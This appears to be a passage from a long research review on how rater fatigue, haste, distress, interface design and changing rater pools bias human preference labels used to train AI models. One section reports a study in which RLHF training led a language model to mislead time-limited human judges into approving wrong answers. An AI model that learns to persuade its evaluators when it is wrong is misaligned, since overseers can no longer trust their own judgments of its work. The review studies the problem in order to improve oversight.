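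Public voting sites could supply much better estimates because they collect thousands of votes and assign sides at random. Some researchers already include a term for side in their calculations. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does so with a method from 1977, for more than 18,000 human judgments of chatbot answers that differ only in where an advertisement appears. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes the term when studying which features of AI-written data analyses win votes, but treats it as a correction and does not report its value. Its 2,038 votes would be enough to estimate the term to within roughly 0.1, so a bias that split votes 55 to 45 between evenly matched analyses would be clearly visible.

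## Do tired or hurried raters judge differently?

Measurements of order effects and side bias average over raters who may have differed in how tired or hurried they were. Tiredness and haste both make choices less reliable, but haste can also strengthen a rater's existing bias. The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists have used since the 1970s to describe quick choices between two options, shows why.

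### How a choice builds up

Imagine a running tally that starts at zero once the rater has taken in the two outputs. It moves up with evidence for the better output and down with evidence for the worse one. On average it climbs at a rate *v*, but it also jitters at random. The rater chooses the better output if the tally reaches a boundary *a* before it reaches −*a*, and the worse output otherwise. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the resulting formulas:

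$$P(\text{better}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}} \qquad\qquad \text{mean decision time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

Here tanh(*av*) is the share of right choices minus the share of wrong ones. The formula on the left is the Bradley-Terry model with a margin of 2*av*. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) points out that the two models cannot be told apart from the choices alone. A fitted margin therefore reflects how the rater was working as well as how far apart the outputs are.

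The boundary *a* is the amount of evidence a rater wants before deciding, and haste lowers it. The rate *v* is higher when one output is clearly better. A tired rater who takes in less per second would have a lower *v*, though this is an assumption about tiredness and not part of the model. In the table, three invented raters compare the same pair, with one unit of time set to 30 seconds:

| Rater | *v* | *a* | Chooses the better output | Mean decision time |
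|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert and careful | 1 | 1 | 88% | 23 seconds |
| Tired | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 28 seconds |
| Hurried | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 7 seconds |

Halving either number does the same damage to the labels, but the tired rater takes four times as long as the hurried one.

Haste and tiredness also have different effects on a rater who leans toward one side. *Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data* (2016) describes a version of the model in which the tally can start closer to one boundary than the other. Suppose the two outputs are equally good and the tally starts 0.1 from the midpoint, toward the left output's boundary. The left output then wins with probability (*a* + 0.1)/(2*a*), which is 55% when *a* is 1 and 60% when *a* is 0.5. Haste that halves *a* in this way doubles the side term used for side bias, from 0.2 to 0.4. Tiredness leaves the probability at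 55%, because *v* is already zero for a tied pair.

Haste also increases the effect of a rater's leaning toward one side when one output is better. With *v* at 1, the careful rater picks the better output 91% of the time if it is on the favored side and 85% if it is on the other, while the hurried rater picks it 81% and 64% of the time. Collecting more labels from hurried raters would average out their random variation, but it wouldn't remove this gap.

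This result assumes that the leaning is a fixed amount of evidence. If a hurried rater's leaning shrank in proportion to the boundary, the favored side would win 55% of tied pairs at any speed. The model also suits snap decisions better than comparisons of two long answers, where raters reread, check facts and change their minds.

### Months of labeling photographs

In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) looked for signs of tiredness in about nine million labels from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers described parts of photographs, wrote questions and answers about photographs, or checked whether other people's questions and answers were correct. The researchers followed people who had completed at least 100 tasks, which took five hours or more. They counted a description or an answer as correct if at least two of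 three other workers accepted it, and a check as correct if it matched the majority.

Average accuracy barely changed, going from 97.9% to 96.6% for descriptions, from 88.4% to 87.5% for questions and answers, and from 88.1% to 89.0% for checks. Individual workers' accuracy was also steady, typically rising or falling by about 3 points. The checkers got faster, going from 4.5 seconds per item to 3.4.

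Some changes did not show up in accuracy. Descriptions and questions became a little more repetitive, and about 7% of the people writing descriptions fell back on stock phrases that fit almost any picture. These phrases counted as correct because they were true.

Hata and colleagues measured time as a percentage of all the work a person ever did on the task, which could be spread over weeks or months. If workers did worse in the last hour of every evening, those hours would be scattered along the whole curve, which would stay flat. The result is strong evidence that workers do not wear out over months, but it gives little evidence about whether they tire within a session.

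Workers could also stop whenever they liked, and tired people may have done so. An experiment by the same researchers shows how much quitting can matter. They randomly assigned 1,134 workers to a lenient or a strict standard, which required them to get 70% or 96% of hidden test questions right to have their work accepted. Half of the workers could see their score and the standard. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four groups, so people did not adjust their effort to the standard, but it did affect whether they kept working. Of the 267 workers who could see the strict standard, 200 stopped once their score fell below it.

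### Three students and 3,500 tweets

Agreement between raters fell steeply in a smaller project. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a training round, the students labeled seven batches of 500 tweets. The researchers measured agreement with a kappa statistic, which is 0 if raters agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. With five labels, this means that two students gave the same label to about 94% of tweets in the first batch and 68% in the last.

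The students' runs of identical labels also grew longer, from an average of about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was clearest for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues took it as a sign that the students were labeling without much thought. But runs also get longer when one label becomes more common. If the tweets came in random order with the label shares of the finished dataset (43% neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive), an attentive rater's runs would average 1.6 labels. With shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, they would average 1.85. The longer runs could therefore come from a change in the tweets, or in how a student told neutral tweets from negative ones, even if the students were still paying attention.

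Abdulmumin and colleagues found that the best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students had labeled a tweet:

| Time between the earliest and latest label | Tweets | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

The paper suggests that students who label at the same time have similar energy levels and read borderline cases similarly. A simpler explanation is that the students were working together. According to the paper, they worked independently and could not see one another's labels. But independent raters who logged on during the same hour would start at different moments and work at different speeds, so far more tweets should fall in the 1-to-60-minute group than in the under-1-minute group. Instead, the under-1-minute group was more than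 seven times as large, and three people moved through the list in step for 901 tweets.

The pattern of agreement supports the same conclusion. Agreement drops as soon as the students stop labeling at the same time, then stays at 0.80 for gaps of up to a day. If shared energy levels mattered, it should fall gradually as the gap grows from minutes to hours. The researchers also describe the line between negative and neutral as ambiguous in Setswana political commentary, yet students who labeled a tweet within the same minute almost never disagreed. Three alert people working alone should still have disagreed on some of those tweets, so the result fits better with students talking to each other or following the most confident member of the group.

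Working together could explain part of the decline. The average gap was less than a day in the first two batches and over 20 days in the last. If two thirds of a batch's tweets were labeled together (0.98) and the rest within a day (0.80), its kappa would be 0.92, the same as the first batch's. The drop from about 0.80 to 0.60 would need another explanation. It could be tiredness or the university calendar, since the fifth batch, where agreement fell most sharply, coincided with tests and deadlines. The students may also have forgotten parts of the guidelines or come to interpret them slightly differently.

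Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend live sessions in which all raters label the same tweets at the same time. Such sessions would raise agreement whether or not they improved the labels, and three labels that people reach together carry little more information than one. They also suggest giving raters a few items from the training round again at the start of every batch, which would be a better test of drift.

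### Why the results differ

Most of the photograph labels were matters of fact. In the drift-diffusion model, an obvious item has a high *v*, so a rater can get worse without making many mistakes. Halving either *v* or *a* lowers accuracy from 88% to 73% for the pair in the table, but only from almost 100% to 98% if *v* starts at 4 instead of 1. Obvious items can't be the whole explanation, though, because the checkers in Hata and colleagues' data matched the majority only 88% of the time and still did not get worse.

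The two teams also measured different things. Agreement between two people falls faster than either person's accuracy, because an error by just one of them makes them disagree. If every tweet had one right label, the students chose between two options, and their errors were independent, a fall in agreement from 94% to 68% would correspond to a fall in accuracy from 97% to 80%. Agreement can also fall without anyone becoming less careful, for example if one student starts labeling plain reports of bad news as negative while another keeps labeling them neutral.

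The Mechanical Turk workers could leave when they got tired, but the same three students labeled all seven batches, and two of them finished the last one the day before a university break from non-academic activities. Preference labeling is subjective, like the students' task. It may resemble either project in how freely raters can quit, since some pick up tasks when they please and others work shifts with quotas.

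Raters may also improve before they get worse. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou, 2018) studied 44 students who labeled tweets about a US presidential debate. The researchers trained simple prediction programs on each student's labels, assuming that more reliable labels would produce better predictions. Programs trained on easy tweets outperformed those trained on difficult ones in 36 of 54 comparisons when the labels came from a student's 26th to 50th tweets, but in only 13 of 54 when they came from the first 25. Räbiger and colleagues suggest that early labels were so noisy that a tweet's difficulty hardly mattered. This evidence is indirect, and the researchers discarded labels after the 50th tweet to avoid tired raters, but it lends some support to learning, rather than tiredness, as an explanation for the drift that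 Beck and colleagues observed.

### Setting a time limit

Experiments can vary haste more easily than tiredness. Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, reported that time limits improved raters' judgments, with the best results at 25 to 30 seconds. Online workers in the United States and India read news articles and judged on a four-level scale how relevant each was to a search topic. The researchers then compared the workers' majority label with an earlier expert label. Maddalena, in *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, a doctoral thesis, gives the kappas for five topics under different rules:

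| Time allowed per article | Workers in the US | Workers in India |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| At most 15 seconds | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| At most 30 seconds | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Exactly 30 seconds | 0.61 | 0.50 |

Capping the time made hardly any difference. Judgments improved when workers had to look at the article for exactly 30 seconds. Without a limit, half of the judgments took 13 seconds or less and more than three quarters took under 30, so the fixed time slowed most workers down. It seems to have helped more by preventing haste than by adding time pressure, although it may also have kept slow workers from getting distracted.

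Some of the improvement may be luck. The experiment without a time limit used 40 articles, and with that many, a kappa near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.1. Kappa also varied between similar time limits. For the American workers, it was 0.54 at 25 seconds, 0.61 at 30 and 0.54 at 37.5. The comparison is also between separate experiments, so the workers in each may have differed in other ways.

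Very short time limits reduced workers' agreement with the expert. In a further experiment, each worker judged two articles at each of four limits, and every article appeared under every limit. As the limit fell from 15 seconds to 3, agreement fell from 0.52 to 0.39 among American workers and from 0.43 to 0.35 among Indian workers. The drop might have been larger if workers had been equally practiced at each limit, because the limits always came in descending order and workers had the most practice at 3 seconds.

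Maddalena also asked whether a fixed amount of viewing time is better divided among many quick judgments or a few slow ones. With 150 seconds in total, 25 Americans who each saw an article for 6 seconds reached 0.54, while three who each saw it for 50 seconds reached 0.48. Among Indian workers, the 25 quick judgments reached 0.38 and the three slow ones reached 0.49. If haste added only random noise to the labels, taking the majority of 25 should remove much of it. Only the American results fit this explanation, but both sets of results are uncertain because there were so few articles.

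### Judging AI answers against the clock

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) limited how long people had to judge AI outputs. In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. To help them, they were shown an AI model's answer and its argument for it. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether an AI-written program worked, and they could run tests on it.

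Raters judged outputs from a model before and after RLHF, under the same time limits. They approved more of the outputs after RLHF, although the model's accuracy barely improved. On the reading task, their approval of wrong outputs rose from 41% to 65% or from 47% to 70%, depending on the reward model. On the programming task, it rose from 30% to 48%. These increases measure the effect of RLHF on the model, so they don't show how much better the raters would have done with an hour.

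Still, the time limit probably mattered on the reading task. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), or very roughly 3,700 words, which take around 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Raters used the full three minutes, enough to read about a fifth of the passage, so they had to rely heavily on the argument. In one of the two reading tests, they were wrong 58.5% of the time after the model was trained with RLHF, worse than guessing. Lowering *a* or *v* toward zero can reduce a rater's accuracy to 50% but no further. Accuracy falls below 50% only when the evidence a rater collects favors the wrong answer, which can happen when a confident argument is quick to absorb and the passage that refutes it is slow to check.

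Giving the raters who supply the training labels more time might not solve this. The reward model behind the 58.5% figure learned from people who judged similar arguments without a time limit, and the language model trained with it still became more convincing when it was wrong. Wen and colleagues recommend repeating the work with more and less capable raters. Randomly varying the time raters have to judge the same outputs would show how much haste contributes to the problem.

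### Pay per item

Paying raters a fixed sum per pair gives them a reason to lower *a*. If the invented raters in the first table need 20 seconds to read each pair before deciding, the careful rater finishes about 84 pairs an hour and the hurried one about 134. The hurried rater therefore earns 60% more if the employer doesn't catch the extra errors.

The studies of tiredness don't support this worry, but they don't test it either, because neither team assigned workers to different pay schemes. Hata and colleagues paid by the task, so the checkers who sped up earned about a third more per hour, and they matched the majority as often as before. The students labeling Setswana tweets earned an hourly wage and had no financial reason to rush. They also sped up, from about 20 seconds per tweet in training to under 9 by the sixth batch, but their agreement fell. The projects differed in too many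 other ways for this comparison to show whether pay made a difference.

Paying raters for accuracy did not make up for what they missed in the time they had. Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct judgment on the reading task and $1.50 for an incorrect one. For confident judgments about programs, they paid $9 if the rater was right and $1 if not. Raters still approved many wrong outputs. Such bonuses also require a known right answer, and there is none when a rater chooses between two acceptable replies.

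### What response times can reveal

Some researchers want to use raters' speed as data instead of controlling it. In the drift-diffusion model, stronger preferences produce faster decisions, so response time helps show how strong a preference is, which a preference label doesn't record. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) notes that response times can be recovered from the time stamps many experiments already record.

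*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* proposes dividing the average choice, scored 1 for one option and −1 for the other, by the average decision time. In the model, this ratio equals *v*/*a*. Decision times add the most information when preferences are strong. If a shopper skips 99 products out of 100, the choices alone hardly show which products the shopper dislikes most, but how quickly the shopper skips each one might.

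A developer can safely use the ratio only if *a* stays the same. For the alert rater in the first table, the choices give a margin of 2 and the ratio is 1. Tiredness halves both. Haste halves the margin but doubles the ratio, so a rushed rater's preferences seem weak from the choices but strong when the developer uses the times. The margin divided by the ratio is 2*a*², which depends only on how much evidence the rater demands, so a developer could in principle use it to tell whether a less reliable rater had become hurried or tired. This would require many comparable pairs per rater and a good estimate of reading time. The paper assumes that each person needs the same time to take in every pair of options, which is reasonable for two snacks but not for AI answers of very different lengths.

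*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) relies on weaker assumptions. It groups comparisons by rater, or by other similar conditions, ranks each group from fastest to slowest, and trains the reward model to give larger margins to the faster choices. Only the order within each group matters, so a naturally slow rater does not appear to have weaker preferences than a quick one. Grouping by session as well would reduce the effect of a rater speeding up over the day.

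In simulations, the method matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training with 61% to 83% as many comparisons. The response times in those simulations came from formulas, including the drift-diffusion model itself. In the test with language models, Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement between raters as the sign of a strong preference, so the result doesn't show that real response times help with AI outputs.

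Times recorded in real labeling projects have been less informative. Abdulmumin and colleagues found almost the same distribution of times whether or not the students agreed on a tweet, though ambiguous tweets should have taken longer. Maddalena found no correlation between the time spent on an article and agreement with the experts. Both studies measured the total time spent on each item, including reading and pauses. Time logs are worth keeping because they take almost no effort to collect, but they are weak evidence about any single label.

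### Distressed raters

Some raters read accounts of abuse, violence and self-harm for hours. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that prolonged distress changes what such raters reward. Suppose a user writes that their mother died last week. One answer immediately says that the user's pain is completely understandable and stays with that feeling throughout. The other offers brief sympathy, asks who the user has to talk to and suggests a grief counselor. Under their hypothesis, distressed raters would favor the first answer's immediate, unconditional validation more than they would when rested. This would bias ratings in one direction, and a whole workforce could share that bias.

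The reasoning draws on two ideas from psychology: people treat their own mood as information about whatever they are judging, and distress makes them seek closeness and safety. The reasoning is plausible, but raters who have read hundreds of painful messages might instead become numb to emotional language or impatient with it, and prefer the answer that gets to the practical advice.

Raters may carry the distress over from other work, such as labeling harmful content for the same vendor, or the prompts in the preference task may upset them. If the distress carries over, preferences should depend on a rater's earlier assignments. If the prompts cause the distress, preferences should shift within a session as the share of upsetting prompts rises.

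Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. One concerns raters: the longer their exposure to distressing content, the more they should prefer unconditional validation. The others concern the models trained on their labels:

- The validating style should be strongest in replies to prompts about trauma and loneliness, and weakest in replies to neutral questions.
- Models whose raters worked under different conditions should differ most on emotional prompts.
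- Affected models should offer more validation relative to advice or redirection.
- When a user hints at suicide, affected models should lean toward supportive conversation instead of a formulaic refusal.

None of these predictions has been tested. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence of such a change in preference raters. Most of the public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, and it documents harm to workers, not changes in their preferences. Testing the prediction about raters would require records that only companies and their vendors hold. The paper acknowledges that the predictions about models could come true for other reasons, such as a company designing its chatbot to be warm.

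The planned pilot study can't settle the question either. It would use 200 prompts to compare versions of an open model, Tulu 3 8B, from three successive stages of training, to check whether the proposed measures of validating style work. Another AI model, GPT-4o, rated the newly generated comparisons in Tulu's preference training, so no human rater's distress could have directly affected those labels.

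A direct test would randomly assign raters to distressing or neutral material and then have everyone judge the same pairs of answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest controlled studies comparing raters under neutral and stressful conditions, but warn that these would need ethical review because they could retraumatize participants. A gentler test could use raters who already label harmful content, randomizing whether they do their preference comparisons before or after the labeling.

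## How much do the question and the screen matter?

Developers have little control over how tired or distressed a rater is, but they choose every word and button on the rating screen. Shi (2026) argues in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* that alignment researchers usually treat those choices as implementation details. The best evidence that the choices matter comes from hate speech labeling, where researchers randomly assigned raters to different versions of the same task.

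### Five layouts for one task

*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) compared five screen layouts for labeling tweets as hateful, offensive, both or neither. The 917 participants, recruited in the United States, all received the same definitions and examples of hate speech and offensive language. Each person used one layout to judge up to 50 tweets from a set of 3,000, and three people judged each tweet under each layout. Beck and colleagues later checked these labels for order effects.

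| Layout | Marked hateful | Marked offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen, plus "neither" | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

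The highest and lowest rates differ by 6.7 percentage points for hate speech and 7.4 for offensive language. Both gaps are about 0.3 in log-odds, more than twice the possible side bias of 0.13 in HelpSteer2-Preference. They are too large to be due to chance, even if some raters are much stricter than others. The smaller gaps are less certain. Kern and colleagues report a *t* of 5.93 for the 1.4-point gap in hate speech between the two layouts with two screens per tweet. Calculated from the percentages, *t* would be only about 2 if all 17,950 labels were independent, and it is lower because each rater supplied about 50 of them.

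Raters who saw both labels on one screen applied 78 labels per 100 tweets, compared with 87 to 91 under the other layouts. They may have ticked one box and moved on even when both applied, or seeing the two options together may have led them to exaggerate the difference and treat the labels as alternatives. Kern and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right. Hate speech always came first, and they say they should have included a version with the order reversed.

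Raters who went through all their tweets twice, answering a different question each time, said yes less often the second time. The share of tweets they marked as offensive was 4.6 percentage points lower when that question came second, and the share they marked as hateful was 1.7 points lower. The researchers suspect boredom, but a slur may also be less shocking on a second reading.

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers found layout effects of a similar size, but not always in the same direction. Putting both labels on one screen produced the highest rate of offensive-language labels there (40.0%, against 33.8% and 35.4% with two screens), but the lowest in the later experiment. A developer can therefore expect a new layout to change these rates by several percentage points, but can't yet predict whether they will rise or fall.

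### What models learned from each layout

Kern and colleagues used the labels for 2,250 of the tweets to train a separate model for each layout, using BERT, an older and much smaller kind of language model. They tested the models on the other 750 tweets. For offensive language, the predictions of the model trained on one-screen labels agreed with those of the other models at 0.68 to 0.75, on a scale that works like kappa, while the other models' predictions agreed with each other at 0.86 to 0.90. For hate speech, no layout's model differed from the rest in this way.

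Kern and colleagues found that training a model on one layout's labels did not make it the best at predicting new labels from that layout, which suggests that models don't simply learn the layout's effects on raters. The model trained on one-screen labels was the worst at predicting offensive language overall, and one-screen test labels were harder than average for all the models to predict. Random label noise would explain both results. If raters using that layout sometimes ticked the second box and sometimes skipped it, models had no consistent standard to learn. But noise can't fully explain that layout's results, because its hate speech labels were the easiest to predict.

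The missing advantage also depends on how the researchers scored the models. One measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a tweet that raters marked than to one they didn't. If a layout halves the odds of a "yes" for every tweet, a model trained on those labels will mark fewer tweets but rank them in the same order, so its ROC-AUC will match that of the other models on any test set. The other measure, balanced accuracy, averages the share of rater-marked tweets that the model also marks and the share of unmarked tweets that it leaves unmarked. It also doesn't measure whether the model matches the raters' overall rate of marking.

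The results therefore count against the idea that models learned layout-specific differences in which tweets raters considered hateful. The models may still have learned how readily raters marked tweets as hateful. Comparing the share of tweets that each model marks as hateful with the share that its raters marked would test this.

An effect on the overall rate is fairly harmless for a reward model, because only the differences between answers' scores matter. A layout would change what the language model learns to write only if it favored one kind of answer.

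### Scoring one answer or choosing between two

Developers can also ask raters to score each answer instead of choosing between two. InstructGPT's contractors scored each output from 1 to 7 on one page and ranked all the outputs for a prompt on another. The two methods can give different results. Ghafouri and colleagues note that psychologists showed in 1971 that people sometimes choose A over B but give B the higher number.

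Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds of judgment on 500 pairs of AI answers. Some raters scored each answer separately from 1 to 7. Others saw the two answers together and chose one or called them equal. The researchers combined three people's judgments in each format and compared the results:

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same verdict in both formats | 40.6% |
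| Tied scores, but a winner when choosing | 27.5% |
| Different scores, but "equal" when choosing | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues emphasize that the two formats gave different results for about 60% of pairs. In most of those cases, though, one format produced a tie. When both formats produced a winner, the winners differed 34% of the time.

Even that figure is hard to attribute to the format, because 13 people did the scoring and 13 others did the choosing. The labels were also very noisy. Given how often each format produced ties and wins, unrelated verdicts would have matched on 33% of pairs, not far below the actual 40.6%. When the researchers had both answers scored side by side, those scores disagreed with the separately collected ones on 58% of pairs. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from noise, or from seeing the answers together, rather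 than from choosing between them.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, used a better design, in which the same people worked in both formats. In a graduate computer science course, 33 raters judged 720 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset. They scored the answers and chose between them at different times, with the items reshuffled. Two people judged each pair, so the researchers could compare a change of format with a change of rater:

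| Comparison | Same verdict | Opposite winners |
|---|---|---|
| One rater, scoring and choosing | 60% | 12% |
| Two raters, both scoring | 54% | 14% |
| Two raters, both choosing | 59% | 19% |

Changing the format altered the verdict about as often as changing the rater did. Some of the 12% of verdicts would have changed anyway because raters are inconsistent, but nobody judged a pair twice in the same format, so we don't know how many.

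Dsouza and Kovatchev suspect that choosing between two answers and scoring them measure different things. Part of their evidence is that the pairs of answers that strongly divided raters in one format rarely did so in the other. But each pair had only two raters, so strong disagreement is partly chance, and the overlap would be low even if the format made no difference. Their results do undermine a common reason for preferring comparisons, that people agree more easily on a choice than on a score. Agreement on the better answer, corrected for chance, was nearly the same in both formats (0.40 for choosing and 0.38 for scoring).

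Scores and choices appear to match much better in HelpSteer2-Preference, where Wang and colleagues had raters score both answers and then choose between them. The strength of the preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. But people who have just given one answer a 4 and the other a 2 are unlikely to choose the second, so this design probably hides some of the effect of the format.

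Wang and colleagues also argue that choosing between answers captures finer distinctions, because raters showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores. But many of those preferences could have arisen by chance. Raters had to pick a winner, and the researchers kept only the three most similar labels out of three to five. If each rater chose at random between "slightly better" for one answer and "slightly better" for the other, the three kept labels would agree in 25% of pairs with three raters, 63% with four and 100% with five. The figure for five is 100% because at least three of the five raters must pick the same answer.

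Whether raters scored answers or chose between them made little difference to the reward models that Wang and colleagues trained on these data. On RewardBench, a test of picking the better of two answers, a model trained on helpfulness scores got 93.0%. The best model trained only on choices got 92.7%, and one trained on scores and then on choices got 93.7%.

Bansal and colleagues found a larger difference when they changed the format of the final test. They trained one reward model on an AI rater's scores and another on its choices, then used each to select the best of 64 answers to a prompt. People judged the selected answers against those of an older OpenAI model. When people chose between answers, the choice-trained model's selections won 45.1% of the time and the score-trained model's won 39.2%. When people scored the answers, the score-trained model did better by 0.7 points. With 553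 test prompts, the 6-point gap is barely larger than chance would explain, and the 0.7-point gap is well within chance. Still, a developer who trains and tests with the same format could overestimate how much a model has improved.

### Changing the question, the training or the display

Some researchers deliberately change the question or the screen so that a learning algorithm can interpret the labels correctly. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) did this with a simple driving game instead of AI-written text. A vehicle loses a point for every move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 points for reaching its destination. Participants learned these rules and then compared pairs of short paths.

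A rater can reasonably judge a path by the points it collects or by how good the driver's decisions are. The paper illustrates the difference with a lottery: winning is better than losing, but buying the ticket was a poor decision either way. An algorithm must assume that raters use one standard, and it will learn the wrong lesson if they use the other. The researchers randomly assigned people to an ordinary version of the task or to one that encouraged a particular standard:

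| Change | People per group | Toward points | Toward good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the relevant number for each path | 39 to 43 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Teaching people to calculate the number | 10 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Teaching it in one game and testing in another | 10 | Clear shift | No shift |
| Changing only the question | 9 | Small shift | No significant shift |

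The ordinary question was "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers also asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage raters to count points, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to make them think about decisions. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, they asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get raters to consider both the points collected and where the vehicle ended up. Instead, this wording significantly shifted raters toward judging the decisions, so developers should test a new question before relying on it.

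The evidence on wording is weaker than the paper's significance tests suggest. The tests compare individual labels, but each group's labels came from only nine or ten people, and labels from the same person tend to be similar. The researchers also picked a setting where the choice of standard makes a large difference. They expect the choice to matter less for single chatbot replies than for long sequences of actions.

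In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) changed the display that raters use to compare chatbot answers. Their software uses GPT-4 to split each answer into short claims, such as "He has written two short films". It fades the claims that seem less relevant to the user's question and draws links between similar claims in the two answers. Raters can still open the full text.

In a test of the display, 160 people each judged five pairs with it and five with an ordinary side-by-side screen. They made the "correct" choice 66.3% of the time with the display and 61.6% with the ordinary screen, but took an average of 18 seconds longer per judgment with the display. The gain was larger (6.4 points) among people who were not always fully certain of their choices.

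The study used only ten pairs of answers, so a different ten might have given another result. The extra time may also explain part of the gain, since Maddalena's workers seemed to do better when they had to spend longer on each article. Slowing down the raters who used the ordinary screen would show whether splitting answers into claims helps beyond the effect of the extra time.

The display could also bias ratings in one direction, because an AI model decides which claims to fade. If a user asking about funeral costs mentions a bereavement, the software might fade a sentence of sympathy and leave the prices in dark type. Shi and colleagues recognize the risk of bias and say the display is poorly suited to judging tone, style or coherence. One participant warned that raters might analyze the claims without reading the answer as a whole.

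### When is a changed label a better label?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had set the rules of the game, so they could check whether their changes helped by training an algorithm on each group's labels and measuring how well the resulting vehicle drove. Teaching people to count points made their labels fit the algorithm's assumption better, but the resulting vehicle was less likely to drive well than one trained on ordinary labels. They attribute this to a known difficulty in recovering the rules from labels of this kind. Teaching people to judge decisions in one game didn't measurably change their labels in another, yet the vehicle trained on those labels drove better. Labels that fit the algorithm's assumption better are therefore not enough to show that it has learned what people want.

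Shi and colleagues had no such answer key, so they counted a choice as correct if it matched the preference label already in the Anthropic dataset. The new display therefore brought raters closer to earlier human judgments, which is an improvement only if those judgments were good. If the original raters had favored a confident but wrong answer, a display that exposed the error would have lowered the measured accuracy.

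It is debatable whether the tweets even have a correct label. If the written definition of hate speech settles every case, at most one of the five rates can be right, and experts applying the definition could find out which layout comes closest. If the answer depends on the reader, the layouts measure slightly different things and none of them is wrong. Kern and colleagues suggest collecting labels under several layouts, rather than choosing one, and documenting the design.

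Agreement between raters can't show which question or display to use. In HelpSteer2-Preference, discarding outlying labels and pairs without a clear winner raised agreement from 0.49 to 0.88, although no rater had changed a judgment. Large samples can also give stable results under more than one display. Ai and colleagues had people compare chatbot answers containing advertisements, with and without a label on the ad. Random halves of the judgments for each version gave almost the same results (reliability was 0.975 with the label and 0.966 without it). Since both sets of preferences are reproducible, a developer must still decide whether users should know that they are reading an ad.

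*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of PRISM participants' stated preferences, recommends judging such statements by how well they serve their intended use, such as predicting a person's next choice. A developer deciding whether to collect scores or comparisons could train a reward model on each and test which better predicts how satisfied people are after using an answer. Testing both models on further comparisons instead could favor the one trained on comparisons, as may have happened in Bansal and colleagues' study.

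## What happens when the pool of raters changes?

A project's raters can change over a year even if the question and the rating interface stay the same. A vendor may open an office in another country, specialists may replace crowd workers (people who pick up small tasks online), some raters may quit, or a new screening test may reject people who would have passed the old one.

A change in the pool of raters can change the average preference. Suppose 60% of group X and 40% of group Y prefer answer A to answer B. If each group supplies half of the labels, A wins 50% of them. If the vendor then recruits more raters from group X, so that the group supplies 80% of the labels, A wins 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%. The fitted margin, in log-odds, rises from 0 to 0.24 even though nobody has changed their mind. Collecting more labels from the new mix will only make the estimate of the new margin more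 precise.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes a project with high rater turnover. The researchers hired raters through one freelancing site and two labeling companies, kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and fired the weakest performers. To catch drift, they included comparisons between an early model's summaries and reference summaries in most batches. The share of raters who preferred one to the other stayed roughly constant.

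That check is a good idea, but these comparisons were among the easiest in the project. A shift that moves an evenly matched pair from 50% to 56% would move an 85% preference only to 88%, which is easy to miss. If the share had moved, the researchers would also have needed to look separately at the raters who stayed, to see whether the movement came from changes in who was rating or from raters changing their judgments.

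### Crowd workers, experts and researchers

Ouyang and colleagues checked whether InstructGPT's success depended on the particular raters they had hired. They recruited a second team from the same vendors, without a screening test, and kept its labels out of the training data. These held-out raters also strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened team. The researchers also divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of preferences from raters in the training groups and 69.6% from the group left out.

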